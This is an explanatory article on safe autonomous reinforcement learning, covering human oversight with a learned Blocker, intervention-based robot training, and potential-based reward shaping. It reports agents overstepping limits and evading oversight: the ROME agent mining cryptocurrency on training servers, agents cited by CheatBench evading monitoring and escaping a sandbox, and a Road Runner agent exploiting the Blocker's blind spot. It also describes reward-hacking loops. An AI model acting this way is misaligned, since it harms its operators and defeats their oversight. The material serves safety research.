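# Reward shaping and algorithm design as routes to safe autonomous reinforcement learning

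## Learning by trial and error, and how it causes harm

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program, the agent, learns how to act from the numerical rewards that follow its actions, without being shown the right answer. Engineers use it to control robots and vehicles, to play games, and to train language models that write software and operate computers. Because the agent learns from the consequences of what it does, it can do damage before it has learned not to. A person can watch the agent and step in to prevent this. Reward shaping and safer learning algorithms aim to prevent it without human supervision, by changing the rewards the agent receives or how it learns.

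### The learning loop

At each step, the agent observes the current state and chooses an action. It then receives a reward, which is a single number, and observes the new state. The standard model of this loop is the Markov decision process (MDP), which consists of the possible states, the possible actions, the probabilities of moving between states under each action, and the reward for each step. "Markov" means that the probabilities of what happens next depend only on the current state and action, so the agent does not need to remember how it got there.

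Language models go through the same loop when developers train them as agents. *What Broke & Why* (2026), a set of practical lessons from such training, describes a task in which the agent has to fix a real bug in a real codebase. The agent issues a command, sees the output, and repeats this until it submits its work. The reward then depends on the software's own tests.

A *policy* is the agent's rule for choosing an action in each state. An *episode* is one run from start to finish, such as a game or a delivery, and a *reset* puts the world back to a starting state so that another episode can begin. In a simulator a reset costs nothing, whereas on a pavement somebody may have to go and pick the robot up. The *return* is the total reward over a run, usually with later rewards discounted by a factor $\gamma$ between 0 and 1:

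$$G = r_1 + \gamma r_2 + \gamma^2 r_3 + \dots$$

The agent's objective is to maximize its expected return, which is the return averaged over chance outcomes. A *Q-value* is the expected return after taking a given action in a given state. If the agent had the true Q-values of the best policy, it could pick the action with the highest one.

It has to estimate them instead. Q-learning, a standard method, moves the old estimate a fraction $\alpha$ of the way towards what the agent has just experienced:

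$$Q(s,a) \leftarrow Q(s,a) + \alpha\,[\,r + \gamma \max_{a'} Q(s',a') - Q(s,a)\,]$$

The term in brackets is the error in the old estimate. It equals the reward received plus the discounted value of the best action in the next state, minus the old estimate.

The example throughout is a delivery robot that picks one of two routes at the start of each trip. The short route earns a reward of 10 per trip, even on the 1 trip in 100 that ends in a fall. The long route earns 8 and never ends in a fall. If each trip is an episode with a single choice, the true Q-values are 10 for the short route and 8 for the long one.

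Suppose both estimates start at zero, $\alpha$ is 0.1, and the robot happens to try the long route first. Its estimate for the long route rises to 0.8 while the other stays at 0. A robot that always took the action with the highest estimate would now use the long route forever and never find out that the short one brings more reward. To avoid this, agents *explore*, which means they sometimes take an action other than the one that currently looks best. A common method is to choose at random a small fraction of the time. If that fraction is 10% and there are two routes, the robot takes its less favoured route on 5% of trips. So even a robot that had settled on the long route would still fall about once in 2,000 trips, purely because it explores.

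### Three sources of harm

Learning by trial and error can cause harm because the agent must try an action to learn that it is bad, because a neural network can forget a danger it no longer encounters, or because the reward does not describe what people want. A fix for one of these problems often does not help with the others.

An ordinary agent starts without knowing which actions are dangerous. *Trial without Error* (2017), an experiment in human oversight of learning agents, points out that such an agent avoids catastrophic actions only after trying them, so it cannot learn a task with zero catastrophes. (From here on, a catastrophe is an outcome that must not happen even once, including during training.) In *Learning a Shield from Catastrophic Action Effects*, Shperberg (2022) draws a comparison with a toddler who touches a hot stove and never does so again. An agent that isn't told which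 actions are catastrophic is sure to make mistakes, so Shperberg's method aims to prevent it from repeating any. That standard is reasonable for harms like a burnt finger, but too weak for outcomes that must never happen.

How much trying does it take? If each short trip ends in a fall with probability $p$, independently of the others, the chance of seeing no fall in $n$ trips is $(1-p)^n$. For a 95% chance of seeing at least one, this has to drop to 0.05 or below:

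$$n \ge \frac{\ln 0.05}{\ln(1-p)}$$

With $p$ at 1 in 100 the answer is 299 trips. With $p$ at 1 in 10,000 it is 29,956, or about 30,000. (For small $p$ the answer is always close to $3/p$.)

If a robot falls on 1 in 100 trips, it will fall three times on average during the 299 trips it takes to gather this information. Rarer dangers are harder to detect. If the robot falls once in 10,000 trips, it has a 97% chance of completing 299 trips without a fall, and its record would then be identical to that of a robot on a perfectly safe route. A long clean record is therefore weak evidence about rare, severe harm, which is the kind that matters most here.

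Sometimes the designer does not know about the danger either. *DeepSeek Elastic Compute (DSec)* (2026), an account of the Chinese AI company's infrastructure for training agents, describes an accident in which an agent ran a text search through all the files on its machine. Reading one of them triggered a bug that crashed the kernel, the core of the operating system. Text searches are routine, and the agent probably could not have learned to avoid this one without running it.

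Standard learning methods have no protection against any of this. *A Decade of Learning-Based Control* (Schoellig, Müller and colleagues, 2026) compares families of methods by what each one needs and what it guarantees. Model-free reinforcement learning, which learns a policy or Q-values directly without a model of how the world works, needs only a reward function and a definition of the states and actions in advance. It also needs a lot of data, and any safety guarantee has to come from what engineers add, such as models, filters on the actions, or constraints.

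An agent can forget what it learned from an accident. In a small problem, it can keep a table with one Q-value for every state and action, and each value changes only when the agent gets new experience of that state and action. The delivery robot with its two routes would therefore not forget. But a robot that steers by camera encounters far more states than any table can hold, so it needs a neural network to estimate the Q-values. The network uses the same weights for every state, so training on one state also changes the estimates for others.

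Lipton, Azizzadenesheli and colleagues (2018), in *Combating Reinforcement Learning's Sisyphean Curse with Intrinsic Fear*, explain why agents are particularly prone to forgetting dangers. A good policy stops visiting dangerous states, so those states make up a shrinking share of the training data. Eventually the data no longer keeps the network's estimates for them accurate, and the policy can drift back. A large penalty does not fix this by itself, because it affects the network only through stored experiences and stops working once newer experiences have replaced the accidents. Storing every experience only slows the process, since the accidents still become an ever smaller fraction of the data.

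One demonstration uses a toy game called Adventure Seeker. A player stands on a hill that slopes up to the right, at a position between 0 and 1. Each turn moves the player 0.01 to the left or right, plus some noise, and the reward is the player's height. Going off either end is a catastrophe. A trivial policy solves the game by moving right below some threshold and left above it. A deep Q-network, a neural network that estimates Q-values, quickly learns a good policy. With further training, it collapses into always moving right, and the player goes over the edge.

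Newer algorithms still lose old skills as they learn new ones. In *Assessing Robustness to Catastrophic Forgetting in Continual Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Nolle, Dusparic and colleagues (2026) used three algorithms to train agents to park a simulated car. The agents trained on four tasks in turn, each lasting 500,000 steps and differing only in the angle of the parking space. PPO, which discards its data after each round of learning, and Drama, which trains inside a learned model of the world, lost most of their skill at perpendicular parking, the first task, soon after the second began. SAC, which learns from a buffer of its last million steps, kept the skill until about step 1.25 million. By then, new data had overwritten roughly half of the perpendicular-parking data.

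When Nolle and colleagues mixed the four tasks together instead, the agents did about as well on each as agents trained on that task alone. So the networks had enough capacity, and the order of experience caused the forgetting. The researchers also tried training PPO with a standard remedy that discourages changes to weights that mattered for earlier tasks. On a scale where 0 means no forgetting, it improved the score only from −0.90 to −0.76 at best. The experiment covered parking skills in a small simulation, with three to five runs per algorithm, and did not test dangers directly. The result seems likely to carry over to them, though, because once an agent learns to avoid a danger, that danger disappears from its data. *Trial without Error* measured this kind of relapse in an Atari game.

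Even with perfect knowledge and a perfect memory, the delivery robot would take the short route. The designer wanted parcels delivered without falls but rewarded only delivery, so the robot collects 10 whether or not it falls. After 30,000 short trips and about 300 falls, it correctly estimates the return from the short route as 10, and further training will only confirm that estimate.

A reward that partly accounts for an accident can still lead an agent towards it. Lipton and colleagues imagine a robot barber that gets positive feedback for a closer shave. The feedback encourages closer contact at a steeper angle, but going slightly past the best possible shave would be catastrophic.

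AI developers already face mismatches of this sort. *CheatBench* (2026), a benchmark for reward gaming, cites recent incidents and controlled tests in which agents trained by reinforcement learning accessed information without authorization, tried to evade monitoring, and broke out of a sandbox, the closed environment meant to contain them.

An agent still has to learn by trial and error after its designer corrects the reward. If the delivery robot's designer adds a penalty for each fall, the robot has to fall before the penalty can affect its estimates, and it takes the same 299 trips to make at least one fall fairly certain.

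### Safety during training and safety after it

Avoiding harm during learning is a separate problem from learning a policy that avoids harm. A robot that learns to drive by repeatedly crashing may end up driving very well, but the crashes can cause harm during training.

A robot can be unsafe during training and safe afterwards, or the reverse. If the designer has set a large enough penalty for falls, the delivery robot falls a few times, learns to prefer the long route, stops exploring and never falls again. Now suppose that a person turns the robot away from the short route on every training trip. The robot never falls during training, but on its first day alone it may go straight to the short route, because nothing in its experience has taught it to avoid that route.

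Engineers often deal with harm during training by training the robot in a simulator, where falls do no damage. But the simulator may not be accurate enough. If its builders left out whatever causes the falls, the robot will learn that the short route is safe.

Agents that use software tools often train on real computers, so training itself can do real harm. *Let It Flow* (2025) reports that ROME, a language-model agent trained on Alibaba Cloud servers, took actions that its tasks did not require and nobody had authorized, including diverting computing power to mine cryptocurrency. This raised costs and exposed the developers to legal risk, and a safe final policy would not have undone that harm. The team learned of the problem from a firewall alert, not from the training statistics, and at first treated it as an ordinary security incident, such as a break-in from outside.

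### Where people can act

People can intervene at *run time*, while the agent is operating, by blocking an action or replacing it with another, resetting the scene after something has gone wrong, or answering when the agent asks for help. They can also act at *design time*, before the agent starts, by writing the reward, a measure of cost, rules about forbidden actions, or a model of how the world responds. Here, an agent is "autonomous" if it runs without human intervention at run time, even if people did work at design time.

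The bug-fixing agent in *What Broke & Why* would explore dangerous commands if it were free to type anything, so its developers need to filter what it may run. The filter protects the sandbox and stops the agent from earning reward by sabotaging the tests. The developers have to work out in advance which commands to block, but then nobody has to watch each one. In the ROME incident, the firewall applied rules that people had written earlier, but people still had to compare its alerts with the training logs to find the cause.

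For the delivery robot, run-time work would be a person who walks alongside and stops it from turning into the short route. Design-time work could be a rule that bans the short route, so that the robot never falls, in training or afterwards. But to write that rule, the designer must already know that the route is dangerous. A penalty for each fall requires much less knowledge, only a sensor that detects falls, but the robot has to fall some of the time to learn from it. Most methods for safe autonomous learning involve some trade-off between what the designer must know in advance and what the agent must learn by doing harm, and there is a proof that the designer always has to assume something.

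## What human intervention achieves and what it costs

A person who watches the agent and blocks dangerous actions can get around this trade-off. The person recognizes danger on sight, so the designer does not have to describe it in advance, and blocking lets the agent learn about it without causing harm. In *Trial without Error*, William Saunders and three colleagues measured how well this works and how much of the person's time it takes. They wrote in 2017 that, for model-free reinforcement learning, a human ready to intervene was the only way to prevent all catastrophes. They did not expect hand-written rules for blocking unsafe actions to cover the variety of accidents in a complex setting.

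### Blocking every catastrophic action

In their scheme, a person sees the current state and checks each action the agent proposes before it takes effect. If the action would be catastrophic, the person substitutes a safe one, and the agent receives a penalty in place of its reward. The system stores every proposed action with a label for whether the person blocked it. Once there are enough labels, the researchers train a classifier called the Blocker to imitate the person's decisions. The Blocker then permanently takes over the checking, so the agent can explore at random or forget a danger without causing harm, provided that the Blocker recognizes the danger.

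The researchers tried this on three Atari video games. Nobody minds if an agent loses at Atari, so they had to stipulate what counted as a catastrophe:

- In Pong, moving the paddle close to the bottom of the screen.
- In Space Invaders, shooting the player's own defensive barriers.
- In Road Runner, losing a life on Level 1, which usually happens when the Coyote catches the player.

In each case, a different action at the last moment prevents the catastrophe, so the overseer needs no skill at the game. This makes the test easier than many real problems. In Pong, for example, an agent may make its critical error hundreds of frames before it loses the point, so a person who blocked only the final action would be too late.

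One of the researchers watched every frame for about 4.5 hours, with the game slowed down. The Blocker then took over for another 12 to 24 hours of training at full speed. The researchers set it to block any action that seemed even modestly likely to be catastrophic, because missing a catastrophe was much worse than blocking a harmless action.

Agents trained without oversight caused more than 10,000 catastrophes in each game, while those trained with it caused none in Pong or Space Invaders and still learned to play well. The Pong Blocker also stopped every catastrophe when the researchers applied it to different agents, including one they had previously rewarded for entering the forbidden zone.

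The results in Road Runner were worse. Deaths fell from 0.005 per frame to 0.0001, a factor of 50, but 16 million frames at the lower rate would still include about 1,600 deaths. An earlier version of the Blocker had done much worse. Road Runner has a known score exploit in which a player who dies at the right moment repeats part of Level 1, where an agent can earn more points than on the harder Level 2. The early Blocker prevented the usual form of this exploit, but after 16 million frames the death rate had risen almost to the level seen without oversight. Videos showed that the agent had found a new form, running along the top of the screen to the right-hand corner and waiting there for the Coyote. That position looks unlike the rest of the game, which is presumably why the Blocker failed to stop it. The researchers spent 20 minutes correcting mistaken labels among the Blocker's 20,000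 training frames and retrained it, which cut the death rate from 0.002 to 0.0001.

The agent needed no information about the Blocker to get past it. It tried actions at random, and the reward reinforced those that the Blocker failed to stop. A Blocker that scores well on data from the period of human oversight may therefore still fail later, because training pushes the agent towards any of the Blocker's mistakes that lead to reward.

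### A large penalty without the blocking

The researchers also tested whether a penalty alone would be enough. At the start of the baseline agent's training, a person blocked every catastrophe. After that, the agent received a penalty for each catastrophe, but nothing stopped it from causing one. In Pong and Road Runner, the penalty was larger than the highest return the agents achieved in any episode, so no reward could make up for a catastrophe. In Space Invaders, the learning algorithm cut all rewards to +1 or −1, which ruled out a penalty that large. The researchers call this baseline "reward shaping", but strictly it is a penalty, because it can change which policy is best.

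This agent caused far fewer catastrophes than an agent with no oversight, but its catastrophe rate did not appear to be heading to zero in any of the games.

The Pong agent might attempt catastrophes by chance, because its algorithm, A3C, picks each action at random according to the policy's probabilities. Or it might be forgetting what it has learned. To find out which, the researchers counted the catastrophes attempted by an agent protected by the Blocker. They removed the randomness by making the agent always take its most probable action, and they stopped the learning by setting the learning rate to zero. The table shows attempted catastrophes per episode.

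| How the agent picks actions | Still learning | Learning switched off |
|---|---|---|
| At random, by the policy's probabilities | 0.012 | 0.003 |
| Always the most probable action | 0.079 | 0 |

Most of the attempts came from continuing changes to the network, as forgetting predicts. Switching off learning lowered the rate of attempts in both rows. Removing randomness while the agent was still learning should also have lowered the rate if randomness were the main cause, but it raised the rate from about one attempt in 83 episodes to one in 13. This is probably because, once a catastrophic action becomes the most probable one in some state, an agent without randomness takes it every time until an update changes the policy.

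After the agent had mastered Pong, the researchers also tracked the probability its policy gave to a catastrophic action. The probability kept moving between one in a billion and 0.3. At 0.3, the agent soon tries the action again and has to relearn the penalty.

This evidence comes from one game and one algorithm, but it shows that a penalty can be large enough in theory and still fail in practice. Freezing the policy would not necessarily prevent the failure, since a network frozen when the probability was near 0.3 would have done much worse. Intrinsic fear, the method of Lipton and colleagues, is an attempt to fix the failure without a person or a Blocker.

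### The price in human hours

The person's time depends on how many observations they have to label before the Blocker is reliable. *Trial without Error* gives a simple formula:

$$C = t_{\text{human}} \times \rho \times N_{\text{cat}}$$

Here $C$ is the total time, $t_{\text{human}}$ is the time per label, $\rho$ is the number of observations for each catastrophe observed, and $N_{\text{cat}}$ is the number of catastrophes that the Blocker needs to see. In Pong, a label took 0.8 seconds, one observation in 166 was a catastrophe, and 120 catastrophes were enough:

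$$0.8 \text{ s} \times 166 \times 120 \approx 15{,}900 \text{ s} \approx 4.4 \text{ hours}$$

This took little labelling time because the untrained agent kept trying to enter the forbidden zone. After about 200,000 frames it had mostly learned not to, and $\rho$ rose to around 100,000. If the agent had behaved this well from the start, collecting the same 120 examples would have taken about 110 days of continuous labelling, or more than 300 eight-hour working days. A more careful agent therefore takes more human time to supervise, at least when the purpose is to train a Blocker.

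Human oversight also takes longer when an agent is slow to reach the dangers. In the game Montezuma's Revenge, the algorithms of 2017 might have needed 100 million frames to reach every room with a ledge to fall from. The researchers estimated that overseeing this would take a person at least a year. (At 0.8 seconds per frame, it would take about two and a half years.) They concluded that their implementation would not scale to other Atari games, let alone to more complex environments. People also react too slowly to intervene in tasks that are intrinsically fast, and slowing such a task down may make learning too slow.

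They suggested several ways to cut the cost. A Blocker that learns from fewer examples would reduce $N_{\text{cat}}$. An agent that deliberately seeks out catastrophes early, while a person is there to block them, would reduce $\rho$. Agents that learn faster could help or hurt, since they would reach all the dangers sooner but also stop attempting them sooner. Another option is to call the person only when the agent approaches something unfamiliar, but then the program that decides when to call must not miss a single new danger. (Later proofs about agents that ask a mentor for help take up this idea.)

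### Interventions as a reward signal

Much of the recent work on human intervention concerns robot arms and has a somewhat different aim. In HIL-SERL (Luo and colleagues, 2025), an operator watches a real robot practise and takes control when it goes wrong, and these corrections become training data. Deng, Gao and colleagues (2026) argue in *UniIntervene* that the main problem in this kind of training is slow, unproductive exploration, not catastrophic failure. If so, the operator spends most of the time teaching the robot and only some of it preventing serious failures.

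One way to use interventions is to penalize the steps that led to them. *Res-HIL* (Iavorskaia, Dietz and colleagues, 2026) starts with a policy that imitates 20 human demonstrations and trains a second policy to correct its actions. The three steps before an intervention receive penalties of 0.05, 0.03 and 0.018, with the largest on the step closest to the intervention. Only the first two interventions in an episode count, so the penalties total at most about 0.2, against a reward of 10 for success. The robot therefore gains little by giving up on the task to avoid an intervention.

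On an easy version of a peg-in-hole task, the robot reached 100% success in 8 minutes with these penalties. Without them, it reached only 92% by the end of training at 30 minutes and needed human help throughout. When the robot was not trained to imitate the operator's corrections, success was only 20%. On this task, then, the robot learned more from the operator's corrections than from the timing of the interventions.

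The timing of interventions can leave out most of the task. Suppose that a person stops the delivery robot only when it turns into the short route. A robot that never leaves the depot avoids every intervention too. Pronovost, Khetarpal and Srinivasa (2026), in *The Geometry of Learning to Avoid Interventions*, work out how much the signal leaves open. Each policy has a distribution $d$ over states and actions, which describes how often the agent ends up in each state and what it does there. If $\phi(s,a)$ is the probability that the person intervenes, the policy's intervention rate is

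$$I(d) = \mathbb{E}_{(s,a) \sim d}\,[\phi(s,a)]$$

The intervention rate is linear in $d$, so the distributions with the lowest rate form a face of the set of possible distributions. If the person intervenes whenever the agent departs from the best action, this face is a single point, and the agent can learn the task just by avoiding interventions. The face is large when the person intervenes only over one action in one state, and it then includes the distributions of many policies that achieve nothing.

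In a simulated lunar lander experiment, the expert intervened only when the lander descended too fast near the ground. With RLIF, an earlier method that learns purely from intervention penalties, the lander stayed away from the ground and never landed. The proposed method, RIFT, also penalizes departures from a prior policy that already contains some knowledge of the task, and its lander did land. But the prior has to contribute something of its own. A prior built only from the intervention signal succeeded almost half the time, and RIFT barely changed that rate. All of these experiments used simulated experts, because it is hard to control precisely when real people intervene.

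Real people behave differently from the usual simulated experts. Teegavarapu, Poddar and colleagues (2026), in *Q-OIL*, recorded eight participants supervising a simulated robot on three tasks. The participants tended to take over when progress had stalled for a while, whereas many simulated experts intervene as soon as the robot takes a sufficiently bad action. The participants' corrections were also worse than the demonstrations people gave, and they sometimes pursued a different solution from the robot's, such as grasping an object from the other side.

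The researchers give the robot a bonus for the steps under human control, which encourages it to explore what the person tried without having to copy it. But standard Q-values pass reward back to earlier steps, so the robot could learn to get stuck to collect the bonus for being rescued. To prevent this, one network learns Q-values from the task reward alone. A second network adds the bonus but takes its estimate of future reward from the first, so the bonus cannot spread to the steps before the intervention. When the researchers used a single network instead, success fell as they raised the bonus. In three tasks on a real robot arm, using both networks gave 10 to 50% higher success than competing methods, with almost 30% less human effort.

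Any reward or penalty attached to interventions gives the agent a reason to seek or avoid them. In 2016, Orseau and Armstrong studied *safe interruptibility*, which requires that the agent not learn to do either. As *Toward Recursive Self-Improvement in Physical AI* (2026) notes, Q-learning already has this property. Its update uses the value of the best next action, whatever action follows, so an interruption does not distort the estimate. Designers who add an explicit penalty for interventions deliberately give up this neutrality. That seems acceptable for a robot arm that can avoid interventions only by doing the task better or not doing it at all. It would be a worse idea for an agent that could hide its mistakes or disable the controls.

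Several other methods account for operators' mistakes. Zhao, Jin and colleagues (2025), in *Real-world Reinforcement Learning from Suboptimal Interventions*, make the robot stay close to human behaviour in states where people act consistently, and let it rely more on its own Q-values where they don't. One of their tasks was to hang a decorative knot on a small hook, which people do inconsistently. Their robot reached a stable 100% success rate after 60 minutes, while a method that only imitates the corrections dropped to 40% as more imperfect corrections came in. Overall, they cut the time to 90% success by at least half compared with HIL-SERL. They also found that when operators stepped in over minor mistakes, the policy became reliant on assistance and trained more slowly.

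*BEE* (2026) applies a similar idea to each dimension of the robot's movement, using a model that predicts how a person would correct an action and how consistent the correction would be. It averaged 91.2% success, against 57.5% for the better of two competing methods, and had the lowest rate of human intervention on all three real-world tasks. Humanoid robots are hard to steer by hand, so a robot that imitates its operator can pick up hesitant or mistaken movements. *ROVE* (2026) instead uses experience of mixed quality to learn which actions are worth repeating.

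### Programs that take over the interventions

A program might be able to intervene in place of operators if they mostly step in when progress stalls. *One Demonstration Is Enough for Real-World Robotic Reinforcement Learning* (Liu, Yu and colleagues, 2026) presents AutoSERL, which does this with fixed rules and one recorded demonstration. If the arm strays more than 2 cm from the relevant stretch of the demonstrated path, the program steers it back. If the arm gets stuck near the object, the program moves it to a safe point and replays part of the demonstration. The program switches off permanently once an episode succeeds with fewer than ten interventions. Without this last rule, performance on a drawer-opening task peaked at about 19,500 steps and then got worse.

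On five of six tasks, AutoSERL reached a perfect score over 50 trials at least as fast as HIL-SERL. It took 35 minutes of training to hang a spoon, compared with 70 for HIL-SERL, but 8 minutes to insert a USB plug, compared with 6. People still had to mark which attempts had succeeded. The researchers warn that a single demonstration does not contain enough information for the robot to recover from very diverse failures.

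Deng and colleagues replace the fixed rules with a learned trigger. A network estimates a value $V$ between 0 and 1 for how close the robot is to finishing, and a risk score adds up how far recent progress has fallen short of an expected rate $\epsilon$:

$$R_t = (1 - V_t) \sum_{i=0}^{K-1} \gamma_r^{\,i}\,[\epsilon - (V_{t-i} - V_{t-i-1})]$$

The sum covers the last $K$ steps, with less weight on older ones. A long stall raises the score, but a brief dip barely does. When the score passes a threshold, a recovery policy takes over and steers the robot toward a promising state it reached after a similar failure. Across five tasks, human operators controlled 14.6% of the training steps, 57% less than the 34.3% under HIL-SERL, and success rose from 81% to 88%.

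The trigger and the recovery policy stay fixed while the robot improves. *UniIntervene++* (Lin, Deng and colleagues, 2026) instead trains a scheduler alongside the robot. At each decision, the scheduler can leave the robot's policy in control, steer the arm towards a demonstrated path, or hand over to a program of ready-made movements called CodePolicy. It receives a small penalty each time it uses assistance. It also regularly lets the robot run without help to test how much the robot can now do alone. On a task that involved moving a ring, the share of time that the robot's own policy was in control rose from 36% to 91%. The table gives averages over five tasks.

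| Method | Success rate after training | Training steps under human control |
|---|---|---|
| HIL-SERL | 83.67% | 54.03% |
| UniIntervene, from Deng and colleagues | 83.67% | 18.84% |
| AutoSERL, from Liu and colleagues | 73.67% | 14.29% |
| UniIntervene++, from Lin and colleagues | 89.67% | 0.77% |

The size of these savings depends on the setup. The two UniIntervene papers come from the same group and use the same model of robot arm, and both include a whiteboard-wiping task. On that task, HIL-SERL needed human control for 30.5% of steps in the earlier paper and 63.11% in the later one, while UniIntervene needed 10.9% in both. AutoSERL ran without an operator in its own experiments, but here it needed one for about a seventh of steps. Even so, differences like these are too small to explain a drop to 0.77%.

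Under UniIntervene++, something other than the robot's own policy still controlled 56% of the training steps on average, and nearly all of this intervention was automatic. When the researchers removed CodePolicy, success fell to zero on both tasks they tested. CodePolicy needs a plan for the specific task and a set of ready-made movements, so extra work at design time probably accounts for part of the saving at run time.

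None of these robot experiments counted catastrophes, so they do not show that a program can match the zero catastrophes that a person and a Blocker achieved in Pong. Their methods mostly automate the teaching. Lin and colleagues kept the operator as a safety backup, and the remaining takeovers came mainly early in training, when the robot's policy might enter unsafe states. Deng and colleagues likewise say that people remain important for rare or unsafe failures that the recovery policy can't handle.

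The share of steps under human control also leaves out the time people spend watching. *Toward Recursive Self-Improvement in Physical AI* points out that takeovers can become rarer while total oversight grows, because people may spend more time labelling outcomes, auditing the system and maintaining its checks. With UniIntervene++, the ring task took 131 minutes of training and the operator was in control for 0.3% of the steps, or roughly 24 seconds, but somebody had to be ready to take over throughout the training.

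## Reward shaping that leaves the best policy unchanged

A bonus for the steps in which a person helps a robot can teach it to get stuck, because an added reward can change which policy is best. Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, worked out which added rewards never do this. The designer gives each state $s$ a score $\Phi(s)$, its *potential*, such as minus the distance to the goal. Whenever the agent moves from $s$ to $s'$, it receives this amount on top of the ordinary reward:

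$$F(s,s') = \gamma\,\Phi(s') - \Phi(s)$$

They proved that the agent then has the same set of best policies as before, whatever the potential. They also proved that no other form of added reward has this property in every MDP.

### Why the added rewards cancel

Suppose the agent passes through the states $s_0, s_1, \dots, s_T$. The discounted total of the added rewards is

$$[\gamma\,\Phi(s_1) - \Phi(s_0)] + \gamma\,[\gamma\,\Phi(s_2) - \Phi(s_1)] + \dots + \gamma^{T-1}[\gamma\,\Phi(s_T) - \Phi(s_{T-1})] = \gamma^T \Phi(s_T) - \Phi(s_0)$$

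Every potential between the first and the last appears once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign, so it cancels. The term $\gamma^T \Phi(s_T)$ is zero if the episode ends in a state with potential zero. It also tends to zero if the episode runs forever, as long as the potentials are bounded and $\gamma$ is below 1. That leaves $-\Phi(s_0)$, which depends only on the starting state. Every policy's return therefore changes by the same amount, and the ranking of policies stays the same.

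The same argument works from any later state, so each Q-value falls by $\Phi(s)$. The drop is the same for every action in that state, so the gaps between actions don't change. A nearly optimal policy also stays nearly optimal.

For the second half of the theorem, suppose an added reward does not have this form. Then there are two paths from some state to the end of an episode that collect different totals of the added reward, say 3 and 1. In an MDP where the agent must choose between these paths and the second earns 1 more in ordinary reward, the added reward makes the agent choose the first, even though the second is better.

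This shows only that the added reward changes the best policy in some MDP, and it may be harmless in a particular task. For example, a bonus of 1 for the delivery robot's long route is not potential-based, but it leaves the short route ahead by 10 to 9. To rely on this, the designer must know that the gap was more than 1 before the bonus. Skalse and colleagues (2022), in *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, have since characterized all the reward changes that preserve the best policies in a given task. Mahajan's course notes, *Reward Shaping* (2025), trace a result similar to the first half to Porteus in 1975.

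### A bonus for going in circles

Designers usually add rewards because the original reward comes too rarely to learn from. They might, for example, add a bonus for each step towards the goal. Ng and colleagues discuss a 1998 experiment in which Randløv and Alstrøm rewarded an agent for riding a simulated bicycle towards the goal but did not punish it for riding away. The agent rode in circles with a radius of 20 to 50 metres around its starting point.

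Klassen (2016), in slides also titled *Policy invariance under reward transformations*, gives a miniature version. A row of states leads to the goal. Each move has a reward of −1, reaching the goal gives 100, and there is no discounting. With a bonus of 3 for each move in the right direction, a move forward gives 2 and a move back gives −1. The bicycle gains 1 from each round trip, so it does better by going back and forth forever than by finishing. If the bonus instead comes from a potential that rises by 3 from each state to the next, a move back gives −4, and the round trip totals −2, just as it did without shaping.

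Khabibullaev and Dandekar (2026), in *Policy Invariance Is Not Learning Invariance*, compared the two kinds of reward using PPO agents on small grid maps. None of the 20 agents with a one-sided bonus for progress learned the task, and at the end of training they moved in loops in almost every test episode. Moving back and forth between two neighbouring squares could give a total discounted reward of about 2.0, while reaching the goal gave at most 1.

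### Why shaping cannot make the robot avoid the ledge

The theorem limits what this kind of shaping can do for safety. If the best policy under the original reward is unsafe, it is still the best policy after shaping, whatever potential the designer chooses.

Suppose that the delivery robot's short route runs along a ledge, and the designer gives the ledge a potential of −5 and everywhere else a potential of 0. Without discounting, stepping onto the ledge subtracts 5 from the robot's reward, and leaving it adds 5 back. The short route's total reward is still 10, which is 2 more than the long route's 8. The penalty and bonus also cancel with discounting. If $\gamma$ is 0.9, stepping onto the ledge subtracts 4.5, and leaving one step later adds 5, which is worth 4.5 when discounted back to the previous step. A lower potential makes both the penalty and the bonus larger, but they still cancel.

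The robot also leaves the ledge when it falls, which ends the trip. The shaping rewards cancel only if the potential at the end of the trip is zero, so the robot gets back the 5 it lost even when it falls. The designer could give the fallen state a low potential and never return the reward this subtracts, but that would be a penalty, which can change the best policy.

The theorem also means that if the original reward makes a safe policy the best one, a badly chosen potential cannot make an unsafe policy better than the safe one. A designer can therefore guide the agent with rough guesses.

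### What shaping changes during learning

Shaping can change the order in which an agent tries actions, and therefore how much harm it does while learning. Wiewiora (2003), in *Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent*, proved that potential-based shaping has the same effect on learning as choosing different starting Q-values.

Take two agents that use Q-learning. One starts with the values $Q_0(s,a)$ and receives the shaping reward. The other starts with $Q_0(s,a) + \Phi(s)$ and receives only the ordinary reward. Suppose that both have had the same experiences and that their estimates have changed by the same amounts so far. The first agent's next error is

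$$r + \gamma\,\Phi(s') - \Phi(s) + \gamma \max_{a'} Q(s',a') - Q(s,a)$$

The second agent's estimates for the next and current states already include $\Phi(s')$ and $\Phi(s)$, respectively, so its error is the same as the first agent's. By induction, the two agents' estimates always change by the same amounts, and their Q-values in any state $s$ differ by $\Phi(s)$ for every action. The two agents therefore behave alike under any rule that depends only on the gaps between the actions' Q-values in a state, such as taking the best action with occasional random ones.

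For the delivery robot, a potential of −5 therefore amounts to a starting estimate of −5 for the ledge. The other estimates start at 0, with $\alpha$ at 0.1 and 10% random choices as before. After the robot first steps onto the ledge, its estimate for the short route drops to −0.5. It then prefers the long route and takes the short one only when it explores, on about 5% of trips. It still earns the reward of 10 on those trips, and after 34 of them its estimate for the short route passes 8. This takes about 680 trips, during which the robot falls 0.34 times on average. A robot that favoured the short route from the start would fall about 6.5 times over the same period. Shaping thus prevents about six falls in this period but none afterwards, because both robots then prefer the short route and fall equally often.

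A potential that keeps an agent away from danger can also slow its search for a goal. Wiewiora points out that when starting values are too low, an agent may need a number of steps exponential in the size of the problem to find a goal. With optimistic starting values in a deterministic world, the number is only polynomial. An optimistic agent finds that each action it tries is worse than its estimate, so it moves on to untried ones. This helps it find a goal, but it also leads it to try the dangerous actions. To make the agent optimistic in some places and cautious in others, the designer has to know roughly where the dangers are.

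Reward shaping can fail to help even when the potential is ideal. Müller and Kudenko (2025), in *Improving the Effectiveness of Potential-Based Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning*, used the true value of each state as the potential in a 25-by-25 grid. The agent learned quickly when all Q-values started at 0, but when they started at 1 or −1, it had not settled on a good route after 100,000 steps. At 1 it had to try everything, and at −1 it stuck with whichever mediocre action it tried first. They fix this by adding a constant to the potential to compensate for the starting values.

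### Deaths in the lava

Khabibullaev and Dandekar also counted the harm their agents did while learning. One of their maps is a 9-by-9 grid crossed by a line of lava with a single opening. Stepping into the lava ends the episode with no reward. The agent sees only a 7-by-7 or 5-by-5 window of nearby squares. The researchers tried two potentials, both rising from −1 at the start to 0 at the goal. One uses the straight-line distance to the goal, and the other uses the length of the shortest path around the lava. The table gives averages over ten agents. "Early deaths" are the share of episodes that ended in the lava during the first 500,000 of 3 million training steps.

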